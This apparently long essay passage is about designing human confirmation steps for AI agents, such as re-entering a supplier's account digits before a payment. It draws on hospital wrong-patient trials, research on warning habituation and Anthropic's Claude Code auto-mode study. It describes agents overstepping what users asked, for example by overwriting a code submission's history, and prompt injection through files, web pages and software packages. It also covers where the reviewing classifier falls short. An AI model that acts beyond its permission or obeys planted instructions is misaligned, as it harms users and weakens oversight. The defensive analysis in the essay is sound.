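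The measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected, so it could overstate how well a prompt works. Someone who has just typed a patient's details may feel sure of having the right record and not look again, so retractions would fall even if errors did not. The false alarms probably make the prompt look less effective than it was. If about a quarter of the sequences were never errors and no prompt could affect them, a 40% fall in the total would mean that real errors fell by roughly half.

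### One click or three details

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011. A control group used the ordering system as before. The second group saw a window with the name, age, sex, room number and record number of the patient whose record was open, according to the registration entry *Investigating Wrong-Patient Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Errors* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports that one click was enough to continue. Clinicians in the third group had to type the patient's initials, age and sex before reaching the order screen.

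Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the one-click check reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event to 0.84 times those in the control group (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98). Re-entry reduced them to 0.60 times (95% interval 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are rare, this means about 16% fewer events with the one-click check and about 40% fewer with re-entry.

The click helped modestly, but its interval ranges from a useful effect to almost none. Typing reduced the odds by about a further 29% compared with the click. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

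*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry took an extra 6.6 seconds each time. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders during the trial. That is between three and four orders per session, so re-entry added a little under two seconds per order.

### Why typing may work better

Most of these errors are slips. The clinician usually knows who needs the drug but has forgotten which record is open. *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) cites one study that attributed more than 80% of wrong-patient orders to frequent switching between patients combined with interruptions, and another in which only 3.2% of such orders involved patients with similar-sounding names.

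Suppose a doctor is thinking of a 74-year-old woman, but after a phone call the record on the screen belongs to a 31-year-old man. The one-click window shows "male, 31", but a doctor who isn't reading can click without noticing the mistake. With re-entry, the same doctor types the woman's initials, age and sex from memory, and the software detects that they don't match the open record. A doctor who copies the details from the screen instead has to read them, and may then notice that they are wrong.

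This explanation is plausible, but the trial does not prove it, because typing also slows people down. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in five emergency departments of a window that required no typing but made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, nearly twice the fall with the plain click in the earlier trial. The hospitals and methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but some of the benefit of re-entry may come from the pause.

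*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a later re-entry system at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx. Clinicians there said informally that they often noticed they had the wrong patient when the prompt appeared, before they had typed anything. Their remarks also suggest that retrieval is only part of the explanation. A trial with a fourth group, who waited 6.6 seconds and then clicked, could separate the effect of retrieval from that of the delay.

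### Later results, including the weak ones

In the five emergency departments, the rate of wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and was still 24.8% below its original level two years later. Green and colleagues did not assign clinicians at random, though they still found the initial reduction when they used hospital inpatients for comparison. Other changes in the departments over the two years could have hidden a larger weakening of the effect or caused the small one.

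At St. Barnabas, clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. Near misses in the emergency department fell 35%, from 6.125 a week to 4, over eight weeks in late 2015. This is weaker evidence than the trial because there was no control group and eight weeks at four a week is only about 32 events. It shows that re-entering details can work in another hospital, but not how long the effect lasts.

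*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of a different approach, in which 3,356 clinicians could open either one patient record at a time or up to four. The restriction showed no clear benefit, with an odds ratio for errors of 1.03 and an interval of 0.90 to 1.20. The clinicians who could open four mostly used one anyway, so the trial was a poor test of whether several open records cause errors, but it does suggest that a sensible restriction may change very little in practice.

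Photographs may have a similar effect to re-entry without the typing. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's picture. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photographs may differ from those without in other ways. But a face is quick to check against memory. On the Norvik card, the date of the last payment to the same account serves a similar purpose. Norvik's logo would not, because it identifies the firm but not who owns the account.

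### The agent has already filled in the details

The clinicians in these studies started the orders themselves, with a patient in mind. Typing works for them because it compares two separate sources, the clinician's memory and the open record. An employee who asks an agent to pay an invoice has no memory of the account number. If the card shows "account ending 9150" above an empty field and asks for the last four digits, the employee will type 9150, and the digits will match even if the account belongs to a fraudster.

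Copying a detail from the card is worse than not typing it at all if it makes the check look thorough. The company's records would show that a person entered the account number by hand, even though that person only repeated the agent's choice. The employee has to get the detail from somewhere other than the agent, such as their own knowledge or a source document, and the card should hide the value until they have entered it.

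The right source for the retyped account number depends on the error. If the agent misread a digit on the invoice, typing the number from the invoice would reveal the mistake. If a fraudster wrote the invoice, the employee would copy the fraudster's number and it would match the agent's. If Norvik really has changed banks, an older invoice shows only the old account, so the employee has to get the new number from Norvik by phone.

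Software can compare the invoice with the tool call without anyone typing, so it is best to ask people to re-enter only facts that they know or can find out but the software can't. If an agent operates the screen, it must also be unable to fill in the field.

### Typing a name before a deletion

In some tools for programmers, users already have to type the name of a database or project before deleting it. This guards against the same kind of slip as the hospital prompt. Someone who means to delete `orders-test` but has opened `orders-live` may notice the mistake when typing `orders-live`.

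Cloudscape Design System extends the practice to agents. For an irreversible action on a single resource, it recommends a confirmation input and keeps the "Allow" button disabled until the typed phrase matches. For an action on several resources, it recommends a warning that lists them, and it advises designers to use only one of the two forms. Oddly, deleting one database then takes more effort than deleting three. Typing three names would be tedious, so a designer could instead ask the user to enter the number of databases or show a separate card for the one that matters most.

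A fixed confirmation word such as "delete" is the same on every card, so typing it shows only that the person meant to approve something. Typing the name of the resource is better because it directs attention to what will be deleted. But when an agent has picked the resource, a name copied from the card has the same weakness as the account number.

In Cloudscape's example, a user asks the agent to remove the staging databases "we stopped using", and the agent finds three. Other services still refer to two of them. Typing all three names correctly would not show whether anyone still needed them, so the sentence about the other services is more useful than the typing. To make re-entry work here, the software could ask the user to name the databases before it shows the agent's list, then point out any that appear only on the agent's list. This would suit a team that knows its databases, but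 not a user who asked the agent because nobody remembered what was there.

### Asking people for a reason

Another way to add effort is to make people explain their approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose "reasoning probes", short questions at high-stakes moments such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also propose that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot sway them. This is close to having users re-enter details from their own knowledge. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

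The nearest test again comes from hospitals. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, studied a prompt that asked for the missing diagnosis when a clinician ordered certain drugs for a patient whose record listed no condition that the drug treats. The prompt had no effect on wrong-patient orders that clinicians placed and then retracted. But clinicians more often abandoned an order before signing it and then ordered the same drug for someone else. These events rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders.

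Lambert counts each abandoned order as an error that the clinician caught, and concludes that the prompt improved safety. This count may be too high. Some clinicians may have given up on an order because the prompt annoyed them, then ordered the same common drug for their next patient. Others may have been about to notice the mistake anyway. If the prompt had stopped many errors that would otherwise have gone through, retractions should have fallen, as Lambert had predicted.

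The study by Green and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Clinicians abandoned about 5 in 1,000 sessions because they had the wrong patient, but wrong-patient orders fell only from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Even at four orders per session, that drop would account for fewer than half of the abandoned sessions. Either many of those clinicians would have caught the mistake before signing, or the retraction measure doesn't count errors that nobody corrects, and probably both.

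A diagnosis is also easier to check than most reasons for a payment. Clinicians who reviewed the records in Lambert's study judged 88% of the added diagnoses accurate at one hospital system and 90% at the other. An open question on the Norvik card would mostly get answers such as "invoice due", which would be just as true of a payment to the wrong account.

Asking approvers for a reason is useful only if a person or software checks the reason before the action runs. In the Revlon case, the senior manager gave a reason for his approval, but writing it down did not reveal that it was wrong. A question about assumptions might have helped if it had led someone to check the manual.

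### The price of the extra effort

Green and colleagues found that clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each verification window, and that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time in total. NEJM Journal Watch puts the time for an individual doctor at about 2.1 minutes per shift. A hospital may consider this time worthwhile, since some wrong-patient orders can kill.

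Suppose 1 in 100 payments is still wrong after an employee answers a one-button card, and re-entering the details adds 6.6 seconds per payment. Employees would then spend 11 minutes typing for every wrong payment. If re-entry stopped a further 29% of these errors, as in the trial, preventing one loss of €1,840 would take about 38 minutes, which would be well worth the time. But the 29% comes from clinicians checking patients they knew. If employees just copy the details from the card, re-entry takes the same time and the benefit may be close to zero.

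Re-entry is also much harder for some people than the average suggests. In the study by Green and colleagues, the standard deviation of the viewing time was 4.0 seconds, almost as large as the 4.2-second average, so some clinicians took far longer. Someone who selects characters with a single switch may need a minute to enter four digits. A person with dyslexia may transpose them, an error that WCAG 3.3.4 anticipates, and a person with a memory impairment may not remember a detail that colleagues know by heart.

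Several choices reduce this burden. The field should be short, accept spaces, and work with dictation and pasted text. Blocking paste would shut out people who rely on other software to enter text, though it would stop some careless copying. The only time limit on finding the detail should be the request's own long deadline. The employee should be able to look the detail up, or ask a colleague to enter it, without explaining why.

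While the field is empty, the "Pay €1,840.00" button should stay reachable with a screen reader, and pressing it should produce a message about what is missing.

Re-entry systems can fail too. During testing at St. Barnabas, some orders went through without the prompt. Another fault stopped clinicians who had misidentified a patient from placing orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. After the launch, the prompt appeared throughout the hospital instead of only in the emergency department. Staff fixed all three faults, but a company should test a re-entry card with wrong answers as well as right ones.

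### Does the Norvik payment need it?

The ordinary Norvik payment does not warrant re-entering the details. The company has paid the account ending 6634 before, the software has matched the amount to the invoice, and the bank has confirmed the name. Typing any of these details again would only repeat what the software has already checked, and would make re-entry one more routine step.

A changed account number is different, because only Norvik can confirm it. The card should then ask for the last four digits of the account, with an instruction such as "Phone Norvik on the number in your supplier records and ask them to read out their account number." The employee should not read the number to Norvik and ask whether it is right, since a busy person may just say yes. The card should hide the last four digits until the employee has typed them, which modifies the earlier advice to show a new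 account number in full. Once the typed digits match, the card can show the whole number for a final comparison.

Four digits are enough, because a fraudster's account would match Norvik's by chance about once in 10,000 times, and a longer number would mainly add typing errors. The software cannot check whether the employee phoned, so a determined employee could copy the digits from the invoice. The instruction makes the proper check clear, but the company still has to rely on its staff to follow it.

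The employee rarely needs to re-enter the amount. The one exception is when they have agreed a deposit with Norvik by phone and no invoice exists yet, which makes them the only source for the figure. The software should then ask for it before the card shows what the agent proposes to pay.

| Situation | What the employee enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known account, amount matches the invoice | Nothing | The software has already compared both |
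| New or changed account | Last four digits, as read out by Norvik | Neither the invoice nor the agent can confirm the account |
| Deposit agreed by phone, with no invoice | The amount, before the card shows it | Only the employee knows what was agreed |
| Email with the payment notice | Nothing | Typing the address would not reveal a wrong attachment |

If the digits do not match, the card should allow one more attempt in case of a typing error, as the St. Barnabas system did. The error message should not show the agent's number, because the employee could copy it. After a second mismatch, the software should hold the payment and show "The account in this request is not the one you entered. Nothing has been paid." The request can then go to a colleague, who makes a new phone call to Norvik without relying on the first employee's notes.

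## The Claude Code study: what happens when people are asked many times

Doctors in the five emergency departments saw the patient-verification window about 30 times a shift, an estimate based on the time they spent on it. A coding agent can show its user hundreds of permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people answer these prompts and explains why the company decided to stop showing most of them. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

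### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

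Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while 86.4% approved it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so keeping the prompt as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that auto mode classified with low confidence, but the experiment did not test this.

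The study doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode approved legitimate actions. But an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a test on 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were working in a throwaway environment, not on their own projects. Deleting a folder there does no harm, so some of them may have understood the command and approved it anyway. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Nobody can tell from this study which effect was larger. Even if people refused three times as often in their own work, they would still approve about six in ten dangerous commands.

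The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point, or how many testers were in each group. Habituation is a likely explanation, given earlier research on warnings, but the figures do not separate its effect from differences between the testers.

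The prompts also showed commands rather than their effects, so a tester had to know what a command would do to refuse it for the right reason. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reproduces the company's chart, whose caption calls the participants "developers", while the article calls them testers. The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a command line could miss the danger on the first prompt. The study is strong evidence against asking people to approve terse commands, but much weaker evidence about a card that states the amount and the account. In the experiment with 80 reviewers, people approved far fewer wrong requests when the card gave more information.

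Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The article does not list the dangerous commands, but most were presumably irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, since those are the actions auto mode targets. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

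### What users approve in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so the same product can get people to push back. This doesn't mean they check plans 13 times as carefully as commands. A plan describes several choices in ordinary language, which gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user who likes most of a plan may still reject it to ask for a change.

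By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

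A user who is tired of approving Python scripts probably wants to stop seeing one harmless prompt, but the rule they write also removes the prompt for a harmful script. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest rules while it is on. For payments, the software should refuse to save a rule that broad, because an option for "all payments" would remove the Norvik card just as the Python rule removes shell prompts.

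Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the mode itself may not account for the whole gap.

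### Why people stop looking

According to a theory used in research on warnings, habituation begins when the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning seems to match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely, without deciding to be careless.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed the process with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Their main result, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), was that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically at the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones.

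*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) extended this to five consecutive days. Each day, fifteen people lay in a scanner and looked at images of warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each, while an eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on a point. The average fell from 9.1 times per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

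Looking at pictures in a scanner is very different from approving a payment, so the same researchers ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average.

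At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, refused 76%. Some of the decline may have been a reasonable adjustment, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app and refusing meant choosing another. But both groups had the same reasons to become less cautious, so the 21-point gap suggests that lost attention caused part of the decline.

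This experiment suggests that a good effect statement won't necessarily keep people reading. The list of permissions changed with every app, even in the group whose warnings always looked the same, yet people increasingly missed or ignored the words that mattered. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a rapid series of identical dialogs, and only 14% immediately recognised that the message had changed. An employee who has approved 60 correct Norvik cards may likewise miss an unfamiliar account number in the familiar layout.

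### Habits from other dialogs

People can respond out of habit to a card they have never seen. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and button texts that emphasised a free choice lowered acceptance. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept whatever looked like one, though they inferred this from the answers and did not observe the training.

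*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of carry-over directly. The researchers asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security message after the first picture. Others first had to dismiss 14 harmless notices about their score. Those notices made people pay less attention to the security message and heed it less often, and the effect depended on how similar the two looked. To check whether tiredness explained the result, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and concluded from their responses that it did not.

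A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports from two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different or having people respond to them differently. An agent's card for an irreversible payment should therefore not look like its prompt for reading a file. If both are grey boxes with "Allow" on the right, every harmless prompt trains the employee to approve the payment.

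### Reviewers who know the agent well

Experience with a particular agent may also make people more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

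The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents' code got better. All four main agents received updates during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They found that approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of 2025, which suggests reviewers had not become lenient about everything, but is also consistent with only the agents' code improving.

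Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully they read. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time probably passed before the reviewer started. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, so they were not approving everything automatically. The study shows that people's answers change with experience, but it doesn't establish whether the change is a mistake.

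### How often to ask

The simplest response to habituation is to ask users less often. *When Should Users Check?* treats how often to check as a question of saving time. If an agent has a 93% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 31% chance (0.93^16) of getting 16 steps in a row right. A user who checks only at the end will usually find an error, then has to search all 16 steps for it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Checking every step avoids this, but the user then spends the whole time checking.

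For each possible next checkpoint, the paper's model adds up the expected time to check, to complete the remaining steps if everything was right, and to recover if something was wrong. To calculate the recovery time, it takes each place where the first error might be and multiplies the chance of that error by the time needed to find it, explain it, redo the steps and finish the task. The software works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total.

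In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, they finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less time than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the intermediate checks. The reduction was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and close to nothing when the mistake came in the middle. For late mistakes, the extra checks made people 4.5% slower.

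These results support asking at a few chosen points, at least for agents that fail often. In the experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. It compared the checkpoints with a single check at the end, not with a prompt at every step. Every error could also be fixed by redoing the work, which is not true of the Norvik payment. The paper suggests, as future work, mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

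Users' sense of when to check is also unreliable. Participants wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, even though the agents often failed at it.

A rough calculation shows how much too many prompts can cost. A confirmation card's value is the chance that the request is wrong, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of wrong requests that people refuse. If 1 payment in 100 is wrong, the Norvik card is worth €3.13 when people refuse 17% of wrong requests and €0.92 when they refuse 5%. Thirty seconds of reading at €30 an hour costs €0.25, so the card is worth showing even at the lower rate. At the same error rate, a prompt for a file edit that would cost €5.00 to redo is worth less than one cent. If dozens of these prompts lower the employee's refusal rate from 17% to 5%, every payment card loses €2.21 in value. The refusal rates come from coding prompts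 and the hourly cost is invented, but routine prompts do most of their harm by making people less likely to refuse a wrong request that matters.

Auto mode similarly lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because programmers can restore earlier versions. An office assistant could also read the mailbox and draft the notice to Norvik without review.

### Approving a plan first

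Approving a whole plan replaces many small prompts with one larger decision, made when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct. If the agent proposes to pay invoice 2017 instead of 2071, the employee can stop it before it does anything. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do use this opportunity.

A plan cannot contain facts the agent hasn't found yet. "Pay Norvik's invoice and send a notice" is a good plan whether the invoice lists the account ending 6634 or 9150. The agent may also read a planted instruction after the employee has approved the plan. Approving a plan should therefore let the agent carry out the reversible steps, but the payment and the email should each still require approval on a separate card.

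### Letting software do the checking

Auto mode's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged calls. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

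Anthropic also tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a code submission, and the reviewer counted this as permission to overwrite the submission's history.

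"Pay Norvik's invoice 2071" would be even stronger evidence of permission, but the payment could still go to a fraudster. A reviewer built like auto mode would receive the request and the account number but not the invoice. Anthropic describes the same gap for computing jobs. If the user never named a job, the reviewer cannot distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to keep planted text away from the reviewer. For payments, checking the account against the paying company's own records partly closes the gap.

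In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop, so the tests show little about how well its reviewing model works. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a harmless-sounding download program that steals the user's data.

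Anthropic recommends in its August article that users still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) rather than rely on the check alone. In the earlier post, it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The advice to review high-stakes changes fits the experiment only if users review them better than the testers did, so it is a reason to improve the card for those changes.

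The question no longer affects only programmers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The published safety data covers only Claude Code, where a typical dangerous action is running a destructive command rather than paying a fake invoice that looks real.

### A card that stays unusual

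Constantly changing the card's appearance, as in the app-store experiment, is poorly suited to payments. Some variations in that research shook or zoomed, and another study moved the buttons. People who use a screen reader or switch device depend on finding the same controls in the same order, and an employee who has to search for "Don't pay" may hit the wrong button.

A better compromise is to reserve one fixed design for irreversible actions. It can have its own layout and heading, while routine prompts take a different form, such as a line in the conversation. Asking users to re-enter an account that has changed also makes them respond differently when it matters most. The research on carry-over supports this approach, but nobody has tested it on an agent's confirmation cards over several months.

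The responses work best together, because each removes a different burden from the employee.

| Response | What it can take off the employee | What it leaves to the Norvik card |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cards | Prompts for reading mail and editing drafts | Every payment and every email to an outside firm |
| Approving a plan | Jobs that rest on a misunderstanding | The account number and attachment, which the agent chooses later |
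| Automated check | Requests that break a known rule, such as a payment above €5,000 | A plausible request with one wrong fact |
| Better card | Working out what a tool call will do | Reading the statement and deciding |

If an automated check runs first, the card should show the check's specific findings, such as the bank's answer about the account name. It should avoid a general label like "Passed safety check" for the same reason it should avoid "You asked for this".

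### Finding out whether people still read it

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Rotation is sensible if the company has enough staff. For payments, long runs are a crude sign of careless reviewing, because if 1 request in 100 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance of approving the next 50 in a row.

The method of the Claude Code study would be more informative. A company could occasionally show an employee a Norvik card with a wrong account number and record the answer. If ten employees each saw one such card a month, they would answer 120 wrong requests in a year, as many as each card received in the experiment with 80 reviewers. The company should tell staff beforehand that it uses test cards. The software has to discard the test request whatever the employee answers, and explain the test immediately afterwards so that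 nobody phones Norvik about a fake payment.
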